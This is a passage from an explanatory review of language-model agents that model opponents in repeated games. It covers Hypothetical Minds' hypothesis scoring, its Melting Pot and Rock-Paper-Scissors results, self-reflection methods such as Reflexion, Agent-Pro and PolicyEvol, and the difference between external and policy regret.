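The agent should choose the hypothesis with the highest *posterior* probability, which is its probability given the evidence. The posterior depends on the *prior* *p*(*h*), which is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, and the *likelihood* *p*(*τ* | *h*), which is how probable the observed behaviour would be if the hypothesis were true. The overall probability of the behaviour, *p*(*τ*), is the same for every hypothesis, so it does not affect the choice.

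The agent uses the hypothesis value in place of the likelihood and does not calculate any of these probabilities. The prior comes from the language model's training, which affects the hypotheses it generates, and from the earlier hypotheses in its prompt. The designers also supply part of the prior. Their prompts for Rock-Paper-Scissors include the hint that "you are just playing an algorithm" and suggest that the opponent may be making the same choice every time. The prior only influences which hypotheses the model writes, because every new hypothesis starts with a value of 0, however plausible it is.

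A hypothesis's value also depends on the order of its correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose one hypothesis is wrong twice and then right three times, and another is right three times and then wrong twice. If the opponent has a fixed strategy and departs from it at random, with the same probability in each round, the two records support their hypotheses equally. Hypothetical Minds gives the first hypothesis a value of 0.48 and the second −0.19, which is too low for it to be shown to the model when it writes a new hypothesis. Giving recent rounds more weight is sensible if the opponent may have changed strategy, but otherwise it wastes evidence from earlier rounds.

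A hypothesis gets no credit for explaining rounds played before the model wrote it. It starts at 0 whether it fits all of the last 20 rounds or none of them. This is reasonable because the model wrote the hypothesis to fit those rounds, and predicting new ones is a harder test. However, the agent has to wait at least four more rounds before it can validate even an obviously good explanation.

The method departs most seriously from Bayes' rule when the opponent randomizes. Each hypothesis must predict a single move, and the program checks only whether that move was correct. Against an opponent that plays Rock 80% of the time, the best prediction is always Rock, which is right 80% of the time, so the hypothesis's value averages 0.6, below the threshold. If the opponent plays all three moves at random, even the true hypothesis that it does so yields predictions that are right only a third of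 the time, and its value averages −0.33. A correct hypothesis can stay validated for long only if the opponent is fairly predictable.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, stay much closer to Bayes' rule. Their agent plays a cooperative cooking game and has a fixed list of skills that its partner might be using, such as chopping or plating. For each skill, it multiplies the prior by the probability of the partner's recent actions under that skill, then scales the results to sum to one. The prior is based on how often the partner has used each skill before, with one added to each count so that no skill starts at zero.

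Suppose there are three skills, and the partner has chopped three times, plated once and never washed. The prior is 4/7 for chopping, 2/7 for plating and 1/7 for washing. The partner now walks toward the plates, and the agent gives this action a probability of 0.1 if the partner is about to chop, 0.6 if it is about to plate and 0.3 if it is about to wash. The posterior is about 21% for chopping, 63% for plating and 16% for washing. This single action has changed the agent's best guess from chopping to plating, but chopping is still plausible because the partner has chopped so often before. Hypothetical Minds does not compute a distribution like this. Its values do not sum to one, so several hypotheses can all have high values or all have low ones.

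However, exact probabilities require a complete list of options. The designers had to write the list of skills by hand, and the agent assumes that a partner would carry out each skill as the agent itself would. If the partner does something that is not on the list, the agent still divides all of the probability among the wrong options. Hypothetical Minds can write hypotheses that its designers never considered, and low values across all its hypotheses show that none of them predicts well.

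### Validation by luck

Four correct predictions in a row are weak evidence when the opponent has only two actions. A hypothesis that predicts no better than a coin toss has a 1/16 chance of getting all four right. If five such hypotheses make independent predictions over the same four rounds, the chance that at least one is right every time is 1 − (15/16)⁵, or about 28%.

| Actions in the game | One random guesser | At least one of five |
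|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3% | 28% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 6% |

The risk falls quickly as the number of actions grows, and is negligible in Colonel Blotto with 28 possible divisions. It matters most in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, which researchers also tend to play for the fewest rounds. When Liu and colleagues extended the design, they played these two games for ten rounds and kept the same learning rate and threshold. They tested the best three earlier hypotheses instead of five, which lowers the chance from 28% to about 18%.

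These figures cover a single run of four rounds, and a ten-round game gives hypotheses more opportunities to reach the threshold by luck. If the agent writes a new hypothesis after each round, keeps testing the five best earlier ones, and all their predictions are random, the chance that at least one reaches the threshold in time to affect a move is about 40%. The chance is probably lower for real agents, because their hypotheses come from one model reading one history, and many are revisions of one another. If the hypotheses tend to make the same predictions, there are fewer separate chances for one of them to be right by luck.

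In a two-action game, a hypothesis that passes the threshold by luck has an even chance of being wrong in each round. Its first wrong prediction takes it back below the threshold, so the agent follows it for two moves on average. That hardly matters over 300 rounds, but it is a fifth of a ten-round game. While the agent follows the hypothesis, it writes no new ones and stops testing the old ones.

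In a short game, even a correct hypothesis takes time to become useful. The agent can write its first hypothesis after round one and test it in rounds two to five, so it cannot act on a validated hypothesis until round six. In a ten-round game, it therefore relies on unvalidated guesses for the first half.

An agent can't tell two hypotheses apart while they make the same predictions, even with a longer game or stricter scoring. For example, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat predict the same moves as long as both players keep cooperating. The agent would have to defect to distinguish them, and the scoring rule gives it no reason to do so.

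### What it costs

Before a hypothesis is validated, each run of the Theory of Mind module makes up to 3 + *k* calls to the language model, where *k* is the number of earlier hypotheses the agent keeps testing. One call estimates the opponent's last move, one writes a new hypothesis, one uses that hypothesis to predict the opponent's next move and choose a response, and the other *k* make predictions under the earlier hypotheses. The default *k* is 5, so the maximum is eight calls. After validation, each run needs only two calls, one to estimate the last move and one to predict the next move and choose a response. These counts exclude the Subgoal module's calls.

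An agent makes the most calls against opponents it does not understand. Over 100 rounds, it makes almost 800 calls if it never validates a hypothesis, but about 210 if it validates its first hypothesis as early as possible and that hypothesis never fails.

Cross and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. Running their agent with the Theory of Mind module for a 1,000-step episode of Running With Scissors cost about $10 and took 45 minutes. A baseline agent that made high-level plans without the module cost about $4 and took 21 minutes.

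### Several opponents at once

Melting Pot also has an eight-player version of Running With Scissors, where the agent keeps a separate set of hypotheses, with separate values, for each of its seven opponents. After a duel, it updates its hypotheses about the player it just met and adds new ones. Evidence about a player who always collects rock therefore doesn't affect what the agent believes about one who switches.

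The agent chooses whom to face next in an additional call. The input includes its current guess about every player and an instruction to look for opponents with a known strategy that it can beat. A validated hypothesis is therefore useful even when the agent can't find the player it concerns, because the agent can look for another player whose strategy is also known.

Keeping the hypotheses separate slows learning. The model needs one duel with an opponent before it can write a first hypothesis about them, and four more for that hypothesis to reach the threshold, so validating one for all seven opponents takes at least 35 duels. In some test scenarios all seven opponents play the same move, and an agent that pooled its evidence could discover this much sooner. The scaffold has no score for a hypothesis about the whole group. When the model chooses its next opponent, the prompt includes a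 question about patterns across the population, but the answer does not change any of the values.

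## How much does testing hypotheses improve play, and what limits it?

Testing hypotheses made an agent built on GPT-4 much better at beating opponents that followed simple patterns, but hardly changed its average score in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the agent failed to work out how an opponent played, it was usually because the language model never generated the right hypothesis. Models from 2025 can, even without a scaffold, find some of the patterns the agent missed, so this limit was probably due in part to the older models.

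### The Melting Pot results

Cross and colleagues tested Hypothetical Minds in four Melting Pot environments: the two-player and eight-player versions of Running With Scissors, a cooking game, and a Prisoner's Dilemma played on a similar grid. The environments have 30 scenarios in total, each with its own kind of opponent or partner. The researchers ran the agent five times in each scenario, and the prompts did not reveal which one it was in.

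Three of the five baselines also used a language model. ReAct writes out its reasoning before choosing its next few commands. Reflexion does the same, then judges how each plan turned out and keeps written feedback for later. PlanReAct makes a high-level plan and breaks it into commands. It is the same as Hypothetical Minds but without the Theory of Mind module, so it is the best baseline for judging what the module adds.

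The other two baselines, PPO and OPRE, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network by trial and error to earn more reward. Cross and colleagues trained PPO, a standard method, for 100 million steps in a population of similar agents. OPRE learns a set of responses to other players' behaviour and a rule for choosing among them. The OPRE scores come from an earlier Melting Pot paper.

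The table gives the average score across the scenarios in each environment.

| Environment | Scenarios | Hypothetical Minds | Best other language-model agent | Best reinforcement-learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors, two players | 9 | 44.9 | 16.7 (Reflexion) | 0.0 (OPRE) |
| Running With Scissors, eight players | 8 | 14.3 | 2.7 (Reflexion) | 0.3 (OPRE) |
| Cooking | 3 | 518 | 384 (PlanReAct) | 110 (PPO) |
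| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 40.8 | 39.2 (ReAct) | 48.8 (OPRE) |

In the two-player game, Hypothetical Minds scored highest in all nine scenarios, while PlanReAct averaged 12.8 across them. Its lead was largest against opponents that always played the same move, where Hypothetical Minds scored between 50 and 64 and no baseline scored more than 31. PPO and OPRE scored close to zero against almost every opponent, which Cross and colleagues take as a sign that such methods adapt poorly to opponents they did not meet in training.

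The advantage is no longer clear against a harder opponent, which always plays the move that would have beaten the agent's last one. An agent can beat this opponent by repeating Rock, Scissors, Paper in that order. After playing Rock, it should expect Paper and play Scissors, then expect Rock and play Paper. Hypothetical Minds averaged 23.2 against this opponent and PlanReAct 21.1, with standard errors of about 5, so five runs are too few to tell which is better.

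Cross and colleagues also plotted the agent's rewards before and after a hypothesis reached the threshold for validation. Rewards were near zero or negative at first, rose shortly before validation and stayed high afterwards. The rise before validation is partly a product of the method, because a hypothesis reaches the threshold only after a run of correct predictions, and the agent usually wins when it acts on a correct prediction. The rewards after validation are better evidence, because they show that validated hypotheses kept predicting well, at least against the opponents for which the agent found one.

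With eight players, Hypothetical Minds had the best score in six of eight scenarios. Some of the scenarios are hard for an agent that treats all its opponents alike. In one, two-thirds of the opponents always play Scissors, and the rest switch from Scissors to Paper after two duels. Paper beats the Rock that the agent has probably been collecting. Hypothetical Minds averaged −2.6 in this scenario, while Reflexion averaged 10.6. Cross and colleagues attribute the low score to a single disastrous episode, which can easily pull down an average of only five runs.

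In the cooking game, the two players work on separate sides of a kitchen and do best if each does the nearest jobs. Hypothetical Minds scored highest with every partner, but its lead was large compared with the variation between runs only with the skilled partner (628 against 403). With a half-trained partner and with one that never moved, its lead was smaller than the standard error of its own score. The version of the agent used in this game also had a self-reflection step borrowed from Reflexion, so its score does not come from testing hypotheses alone.

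### Forgiveness and punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma

OPRE had the highest average score in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Hypothetical Minds was barely ahead of ReAct, but results differed widely between opponents. In this version, each player gets 3 points per encounter if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing.

| Opponent | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | OPRE |
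|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 78.7 | 78.8 | 102.5 |
| Defects | 21.9 | 22.5 | 34.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Cooperates for a while, then defects | 20.9 | 24.9 | 38.3 |

The Theory of Mind module helped most against tit-for-tat. The other language-model agents kept falling into a cycle in which they and their opponent took turns defecting, each in reply to the other's last defection. Each player then alternated between 5 and 0 points, averaging 2.5 per encounter instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Hypothetical Minds cooperated more consistently and sometimes forgave a defection, which breaks the cycle.

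Hypothetical Minds also did well against a player that defects until somebody punishes it. The agent defected in return, then went back to cooperating once the other player had switched to tit-for-tat. Cross and colleagues call this "corrective punishment". The scores can't show whether the agent was trying to reform its opponent, as the name suggests, because an agent that answered defection with defection and later forgave it would behave the same way.

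Forgiveness may also explain one of the agent's worst results. Hypothetical Minds scored lower than all three other language-model agents against the player that cooperates at first and then defects for good. An agent that keeps offering to cooperate after the switch loses points each time.

OPRE's lead probably comes more from movement than from strategy. Against a player that always defects, an agent can do no better than defect too, which earns little more than 1 point per encounter. OPRE still scored over 50% more than Hypothetical Minds against this player, most likely because it fitted in more encounters. Cross and colleagues noticed that Hypothetical Minds often crossed the map to collect items when closer ones were available. They also point out that a fixed policy such as tit-for-tat can do well in this game without identifying the opponent. Movement would not affect scores in an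 ordinary repeated game, where every agent plays the same number of rounds, but a fixed policy could still do well there.

### Which parts of the module matter

To find out which steps produced the gains, Cross and colleagues removed them one at a time in two-player Running With Scissors. The simplest version had GPT-4 guess the opponent's strategy and plan its response in a single call. Splitting this into separate calls improved the results, and scoring the hypotheses improved them further. The full agent, which also refines its best earlier hypotheses, was especially strong against the opponent that counters the agent's last move. Without scoring, GPT-4 could find the right hypothesis by reasoning alone, but not consistently.

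Another version kept the scoring and refinement but removed the prompts about the opponent's strategy, so the model wrote strategies for its own play instead. This version did well against opponents that adapted but badly against those that never changed. Against an opponent that always played Rock, it suggested adding some randomness after a win, although Paper would have won every time.

Cross and colleagues conclude that explicit theory of mind is crucial for recognising fixed behaviour. That may be right, but the version without prompts about the opponent differed in other ways too. It scored strategies by the rewards they earned, or that the language model estimated they would have earned, instead of by their predictions. It also lacked the suggestion that the opponent might be playing the same thing every time, which is the hint an agent needs against a fixed opponent.

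Scores rose most when the agent went from keeping no earlier hypotheses to keeping some. Keeping more than three added little, and scores may have fallen beyond five. Episodes that cost more than $10 tended to have lower rewards, because the agent had usually failed to find a good hypothesis in them.

The choice of language model made a large difference. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B in every environment where the researchers compared them. Llama 3 came second in the two-player Running With Scissors and the cooking game but last in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In tests with Llama 3, changing the learning rate or the validation threshold had little effect, although lower learning rates did somewhat better.

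These experiments show that the module as a whole helps in Running With Scissors, where PlanReAct is a close comparison and the gap is large. They provide less evidence about the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the researchers did not remove individual steps there.

### Comparing the agent with people

In their follow-up with ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, Cross and colleagues wanted to see whether the agent could serve as a model of how people detect patterns and where they get stuck.

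The human data came from an experiment that Brockbank and Vul published in 2024, in which 218 people each played 300 rounds against one of seven bots. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Each bot followed its rule in 90% of rounds. Four of the rules depended on a single earlier move. Two others depended on the last result. For example, one bot repeated its move after a win, played what would beat its last move after a loss, and played what would lose to it after a tie. The most complex rule depended on both the last result and how the bot had changed its own move the time before.

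Cross and colleagues had Hypothetical Minds, now running on GPT-4o, play the same bots. Random play wins a third of the rounds.

| Bot's rule | People's win rate | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beat its own last move, lose to its own last move, or beat the player's last move (three bots) | 58–67% | 74–77% |
| Copy the player's last move | 58–67% | Below chance |
| Depends on the last result (two bots) | 41.3% and 39.7% | Slightly above chance |
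| Depends on the last result and the bot's previous change of move | 34.1% | About chance |

The people and the agent mostly succeeded and failed against the same bots. The researchers measured this similarity as the Euclidean distance between the agent's seven win rates, one per bot, and the people's. The distance was 0.53 for the full agent (a typical gap of about 20 percentage points per bot), 0.74 without hypothesis scoring and 0.94 for ReAct. When the researchers split the people into two groups, the distance between the groups was 0.17, or about 6 points per bot.

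The agent's win rates also rose and fell over the 300 rounds somewhat like people's, with a correlation of 0.38. The correlation was zero or negative for the simpler versions, and 0.81 between the two groups of people. Hypothesis testing clearly makes the agent more like a person, but the agent is still a rough model of one. It exploited three of the simple bots better than people did and lost to a fourth that people beat easily.

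After the last round, the researchers asked participants to describe their opponent's strategy. Some gave the correct rule. One had noticed the bot copying and learned to go through the three moves in order. Others thought the bot was choosing at random. When the agent failed, it wrote similar explanations, including that the opponent chose at random or favoured one move.

### Finding the bottleneck

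An agent that loses to an opponent who follows a pattern may have failed to think of the right hypothesis, to recognise it as right, or to turn it into good moves. To distinguish these causes, Cross and colleagues replaced parts of the Theory of Mind module with correct information.

The agent first received the bot's true rule in plain English. Its win rate rose above 80% against six of the seven bots, close to the limit of roughly 90% set by the bots' random deviations. GPT-4o could therefore turn a correct hypothesis into good moves, at least against these six. The gap that Riemer and colleagues found between predicting an opponent's move and responding to it is less likely here, because the agent is prompted to predict the move and then choose one that beats it.

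In a second version, the agent received descriptions of all seven rules without being told which was correct. It tested and scored them as usual, and played nearly as well as when it was told the correct one, so scoring works well when the right hypothesis is among the candidates. The agent therefore failed against the two bots that responded to the last result mainly because GPT-4o did not come up with the rule.

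The researchers then tried to make the agent produce better hypotheses. Its win rates improved sharply when it kept one earlier hypothesis instead of none, but stayed about the same when it kept more, up to nine. An agent that never validates a hypothesis has plenty of attempts, since it writes a new one after every round, 299 in a full game.

Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not help either. At 1.0 instead of 0.2, the agent did worse against all five bots it had been beating and no better against the other two. Cross and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was considering the wrong kinds of hypotheses, so generating more varied hypotheses of the same kinds achieved little. Some of the decline may have come from badly formatted answers, which were more common at the higher temperature.

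Hints worked much better. One kind described what to watch for. For the two bots that responded to the last result, it defined the three options for a player's next move (the one that beats its last move, the one that loses to it, or the same move again) and instructed the model to look at which the opponent chose after a win, a loss and a tie. The other kind gave an example of a similar rule that the opponent was not following.

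| Bot's rule | No help | Similar example | What to watch for | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the last result (two bots) | Slightly above chance | 47% and 58% | 67% and 72% | Above 80% |
| Copy the player's last move | Below chance | 38% | 47% | Above 80% |

The hint about what to watch for leaves the model only 27 possible rules to consider, because a win, a loss and a tie each lead to one of three changes. A few dozen rounds of data are enough to pick out the right one. Without the hint, the model first has to infer that the last result matters. The experiment shows that GPT-4o could fill in a rule of this kind but rarely looked for one unprompted. Cross and colleagues suggest that the same hints might help people, but they did not test this.

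### The copying bot

The agent's failure against the bot that copies the player's last move is surprising because the rule is so simple. A player can win by playing whatever beats their own last move. GPT-4o often wrongly concluded that the bot was playing whatever would *beat* the agent's last move.

This mistake is worse than having no hypothesis. Suppose the agent thinks the bot plays whatever beats the agent's last move, but the bot actually copies that move. After playing Rock, the agent expects Paper and plays Scissors, and loses to the bot's Rock. It then expects Rock and plays Paper, and loses to the bot's Scissors. As long as the agent believes the wrong rule, it loses every round in which the bot copies its last move.

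The scoring system should soon give such a hypothesis a very low value, but it can't supply a better one. When the agent has no validated hypothesis, it acts on the newest one, and GPT-4o kept writing new hypotheses that were also wrong.

Written reasoning seems to have been part of the problem. GPT-4o beat this bot more often than chance only when it chose a move directly, with no scaffold and no written reasoning. Llama 3 with the full scaffold also did well against it. GPT-4o easily beat the bots that responded to their own last move, but Llama 3 did poorly against them. GPT-3.5 did well against only one bot. Which patterns the agent detects therefore depends heavily on the language model, and a more capable model isn't better at detecting all of them.

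### The most complex bot

Even when given the true rule, the agent still did poorly against the most complex bot, so generating hypotheses can't be the only obstacle there. This bot's rule has nine cases, one for each combination of the last result and the bot's previous change of move. With three possible responses in each case, there are 19,683 rules of this form. Cross and colleagues described the rule to the agent in 352 words.

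To use the rule, GPT-4o had to find the bot's last two moves in the history, work out the change between them, identify the last result, choose the right case and then counter the predicted move. A mistake at any step could produce the wrong move. The agent struggled to apply the rule, and would almost certainly have struggled to find it by itself. Cross and colleagues think that people might manage with the rule in front of them, more time and a way to keep notes, but they did not test this either.

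### Limits of the older models

Cross and colleagues used GPT-4 in Melting Pot and GPT-4o in most of the Rock-Paper-Scissors experiments. Unlike many later models, neither was trained to reason at length before answering. The AlphaEvolve study by Wang and colleagues took its bots from the same experiments by Brockbank and Vul, so the results can usefully be compared. Without a scaffold, the Gemini 2.5 models and GPT 5.1 exploited the second and third most complex fixed-rule bots, a kind that GPT-4o had needed hints to beat. GPT-4o's failure to think of such rules was therefore not a general limit of language models.

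Wang and colleagues also used bots that look for patterns in the player's own moves, which the follow-up left out. Against the two hardest of these, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than random play would have. The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 avoided being exploited but won only slightly more often than random play. They also failed against the most complex fixed-rule bot. Nobody gave them its rule, so it isn't clear whether they failed to find the rule or, like GPT-4o, couldn't have used it.

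These results don't show whether Hypothetical Minds would still improve a newer model's play against the same bots. A 2026 retest of the agent used card and dice games instead. But there is some evidence that keeping score outside the model is still useful. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of Rock-Paper-Scissors games and had them identify each player's strategy from a list of 19. Sixteen of the strategies chose moves with fixed probabilities. The other three chose the move that would beat, lose to or match the opponent's last move.

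All seven model configurations, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were less accurate on the reactive strategies, although the difference was not statistically significant for GPT-5. The models were no more accurate with records of 1,000 rounds than with records of 100, and were often less accurate. A simple program identified every player correctly by calculating how likely the observed moves were under each strategy. GPT-4o had also done well with a list of strategies, but its scaffold scored each strategy's predictions, whereas the newer models had to assess the whole record by reading it.

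Even models that identified the strategy correctly sometimes misapplied it. When they had identified it and had to predict only the next move from a true record of the game, GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time and GPT-5-mini 70%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 97% of the time when it reasoned first and 67% when it didn't. Both GPT-5 models ran on a low reasoning setting, so they may be more accurate on a higher one.

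The researchers tested only DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning on rules that depended on the last two rounds. It usually recognised the strategy but often broke the rule when continuing the game for 1,000 rounds. This is indirect evidence about how an agent would play, because writing out 1,000 rounds is harder than choosing one move. But it suggests the same difficulty that GPT-4o had with the most complex bot. A short program could apply that bot's rule without error by looking up the right one of its nine cases.

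## How can an agent learn from its own past choices?

Hypothetical Minds scores its guesses about the opponent, but in most games it has no separate step for judging its own choices. *Self-reflection* adds a step in which the agent reviews what it did and writes down what to do differently. This works well when an agent can retry the same task from the beginning. But in a repeated game the opponent remembers earlier rounds, so an agent that reviews each round separately can learn to play worse.

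### Written lessons

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that later designers often use as a baseline. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model reads the attempt and its score and writes a short lesson about what went wrong. A program then adds the lesson to the actor's prompt for the next attempt, without changing the model's weights. The program usually keeps only one to three lessons because the models of the time could read a limited amount of text.

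One test used 134 text-based household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The evaluator was a simple rule that made the agent reflect and start again if it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of the tasks within 12 rounds of learning. When it restarted without reflecting, it stopped improving after six or seven attempts. It often acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. Written lessons eliminated almost all of these failures.

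In another test, a model given the relevant text got 39% of questions wrong. Reflexion raised its accuracy by 14%. Part of the gain came from showing the model its previous attempt, and adding the written lesson raised accuracy by another 8 percentage points.

In both tests the agent had help in recognising failure. The researchers wrote the rule for detecting it in the household tasks, and in the question test a program compared each answer with the correct one. The agent was told which answers were wrong but was not given the correct ones. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on good evaluation and carries no guarantee of success.

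### When the opponent remembers

An agent that retries a household task starts from the same position each time, so a spatula that was in the second drawer will be there again. But in a repeated game, the agent's next attempt is the next round, and its last move may already have changed how the opponent plays.

Suppose an agent defects in the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against grim trigger, which then defects for good. The agent correctly concludes that it should have cooperated. But if it starts cooperating now, it will get 0 in every remaining round instead of the 2 it would get by defecting. The lesson is only useful against a player who has not yet seen the agent defect.

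The agent may learn the wrong lesson when it plays against tit-for-tat. Suppose it cooperates for three rounds, defects in round four and gets 10, then cooperates in round five and gets 0 because tit-for-tat retaliates. If it reviews these rounds separately, defecting looks like its best choice and cooperating like its worst, even though the defection caused the 0. Working out which action caused a result is called *credit assignment*, and Shinn and colleagues name it as a main difficulty in writing useful lessons.

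It is also harder to tell when the agent has failed. A payoff of 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the best possible result against a player who always defects, but a poor one against tit-for-tat.

Written lessons may therefore help most when the opponent stays the same. That would fit the Melting Pot results of Cross and colleagues. Reflexion was the best baseline in Running With Scissors, where several opponents never change their move, but it did no better than ReAct in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

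### Revising beliefs and policy

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) designed *Agent-Pro*, an agent that reviews the beliefs behind its actions instead of the individual actions. Before each move in a card game, the agent writes down its beliefs about its own position and the other players. After losing a game, it checks whether these beliefs were correct, whether they contradicted one another, and whether it misjudged anyone's intentions. It then writes guidelines for its own play and descriptions of its opponents, which become part of its prompt.

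The agent tests these instructions by replaying the game with the same cards and opponents. It keeps them if its score improves and otherwise tries again, up to three times. It then compares the new policy with the old one on fresh cards, and the players swap hands and seats to reduce the effect of luck. If the new policy is no better, the agent tries a different one.

The main test was four-player Texas Hold'em against GPT-3.5 and two agents trained by reinforcement learning. Agent-Pro learned from 167 hands, and the researchers then tested it on 100 new ones, each played in 16 arrangements of cards and seats. The table shows the average number of chips won or lost.

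| Agent | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 1.4 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| Reflexion | 1.2 | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| Agent-Pro, before learning | 2.7 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| Agent-Pro, after learning | 4.3 | 1.2 | −1.4 |

With GPT-4, Agent-Pro won 2.9 chips more than the plain model. Writing down beliefs before acting accounted for 1.3 chips of this gain, and learning accounted for the other 1.6. A human player averaged 5.7 chips. Reflexion did slightly worse than the plain model for each of the three language models.

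In Blackjack, where the only opponent is the dealer, Agent-Pro did not improve on simpler methods when it used GPT-4. It won 40.4% of 900 games, compared with 40.8% for Reflexion and 40.9% for ReAct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the game is too simple for GPT-4 to show a difference. With Llama 2, Agent-Pro won 23.1% of games, compared with 12.1% for Reflexion.

Agent-Pro shows that an agent can improve by reviewing its games, but it did so under favourable conditions. It learned before the test, against the same three opponents, none of which was learning. It could also replay a hand to see how they would respond if it played differently, whereas in an ordinary repeated game an agent cannot make its opponent forget a round and play it again. The gains may not carry over to other games either. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that uses past games without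 replaying them, reports that Agent-Pro earned less than a plain model in Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker, but more in two other games.

In *PolicyEvol-Agent* (Yu and Feng, 2025), an agent learns while playing 100 games of Leduc Hold'em. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player holds one card, and a shared card appears later. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action for each card it might hold, and the agent keeps similar estimates for its opponent. After each game, it compares these probabilities with the record of play. For example, it might estimate that the opponent raises with a jack 20% of the time, when the opponent has actually done so 60% of the time. The language model then reviews the earlier games and revises the estimate. It updates its estimates of the opponent before its own policy, so that the new policy takes the revised estimates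 into account.

The agent can only keep such a record if it knows what the opponent was holding. In the experiment, it was shown the opponent's card after every game, but in ordinary poker a player who folds usually doesn't have to show their cards.

PolicyEvol finished ahead of all five opponents, by between 12 and 123 chips and by 46.4 on average. However, a single game can be worth up to 14 chips, which is more than the smallest lead. PolicyEvol also finished 35 chips ahead of one opponent, CFR, which uses a method that approaches an equilibrium strategy. No player can expect to beat an exact equilibrium strategy in a two-player game like this if both play each seat equally often, so PolicyEvol must have been lucky or CFR must have fallen short of equilibrium.

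Yu and Feng also removed parts of the agent and tested it against three of the opponents. The full agent won 29 chips on average. It lost 1 chip without reflection, 15 without policy updates, 21 without beliefs and 40 without its planning step. They conclude that reflection contributes least, perhaps because the policy and beliefs already contain much of the same information. That is plausible, but with 100 games per opponent, the ranking of the parts by contribution is uncertain.

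### External and policy regret

To judge its past choices, an agent needs something to compare them with. The usual measure is *external regret*, which is what the agent lost by not playing the best single action throughout, with the opponent's actual moves held fixed. If the agent played *aₜ* in round *t*, the opponent played *bₜ*, and *u* is the agent's payoff, its external regret compared with action *y* is

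Σ [*u*(*y*, *bₜ*) − *u*(*aₜ*, *bₜ*)], summed over all rounds.

The agent's external regret is the largest value of this sum for any *y*. *Policy regret* makes the same comparison but counts how the opponent would have reacted:

Σ [*u*(*y*, *bₜ*(*y*)) − *u*(*aₜ*, *bₜ*)],

where *bₜ*(*y*) is what the opponent would have played in round *t* if the agent had been playing *y* from the start.

The two measures can rank strategies in opposite orders. The table shows ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against plain tit-for-tat.

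| Agent's strategy | Score | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 28 | 0 | 32 |
| Defect once, then always cooperate | 58 | 34 | 2 |
| Always cooperate | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 64 | 36 | −4 |

Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects has zero external regret in every round. It gets 10 in the first round, when cooperating would have earned 6, and 2 in each later round, when cooperating would have earned 0. An agent that always cooperates has an external regret of 4 in every round, because defecting would have earned 10 instead of 6. But tit-for-tat cooperates only as long as the agent does. External regret is therefore lower for always defecting, which earns 28 in total, than for always cooperating, which earns 60.

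Policy regret corrects this. The best single action is to cooperate throughout, which earns 60, so an agent that always defects has a policy regret of 32. The last strategy in the table has negative policy regret because it earns more than any single action.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) defined policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* because external regret describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the agent's original moves while the agent plays different ones. An algorithm can keep its external regret low by "learning how to make its competitors look bad". Constant defection does this against tit-for-tat, because once tit-for-tat is defecting too, cooperating against those defections would earn less. When the opponent does not react to the agent, policy regret and external regret are the same.

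No method can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that punishes the agent in every later round if the agent's first move was a particular action. The agent can't know in advance which first move to avoid, and nothing it does later will help. The agent's external regret is zero, because all its actions are equally bad once the punishment begins. Grim trigger is similar, except that it can begin punishing after any round.

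An agent can do better if the opponent remembers only a few rounds. Arora and colleagues show that it should repeat one action for a block of rounds and treat the average payoff as a single result before considering another action. If the blocks are longer than the opponent's memory, each average mostly reflects how the opponent responds to that action. With well-chosen block lengths, policy regret per round falls toward zero as the game gets longer.

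Suppose an agent plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat, which remembers one round, and tests each choice for a block of five. If it cooperates for the first block, it averages 6 points a round. If it then defects for the second, it gets 10 and then 2 four times, averaging 3.6. Cooperating is clearly better, although comparing single rounds would have suggested the opposite. If the agent defects first, it averages 3.6 for defecting and 4.8 for cooperating, so cooperating still comes out ahead. But the test takes up the whole game and leaves the agent with 48 or 42 points, when cooperating throughout would have earned 60.

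Comparing the agent only with constant actions has its own drawback, because good strategies in repeated games usually respond to the opponent. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the agent with strategies that depend on the history of play. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with all payoffs divided by ten, two tit-for-tat players average 0.6 each and have low regret by this new measure, while their external regret keeps growing. If both players minimise external regret instead, they end up defecting and average 0.2. An agent can keep the new measure low only if the strategies in the comparison change slowly and neither they nor the opponent can react fully to events in the distant past.

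### How much regret do language models have?

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the external regret of GPT-4 and several other models. After each round, a program showed the model what each of its actions would have earned, given what the other players did. The model then gave its probability of choosing each action in the next round. The prompt included neither the payoff table nor an instruction to minimise regret.

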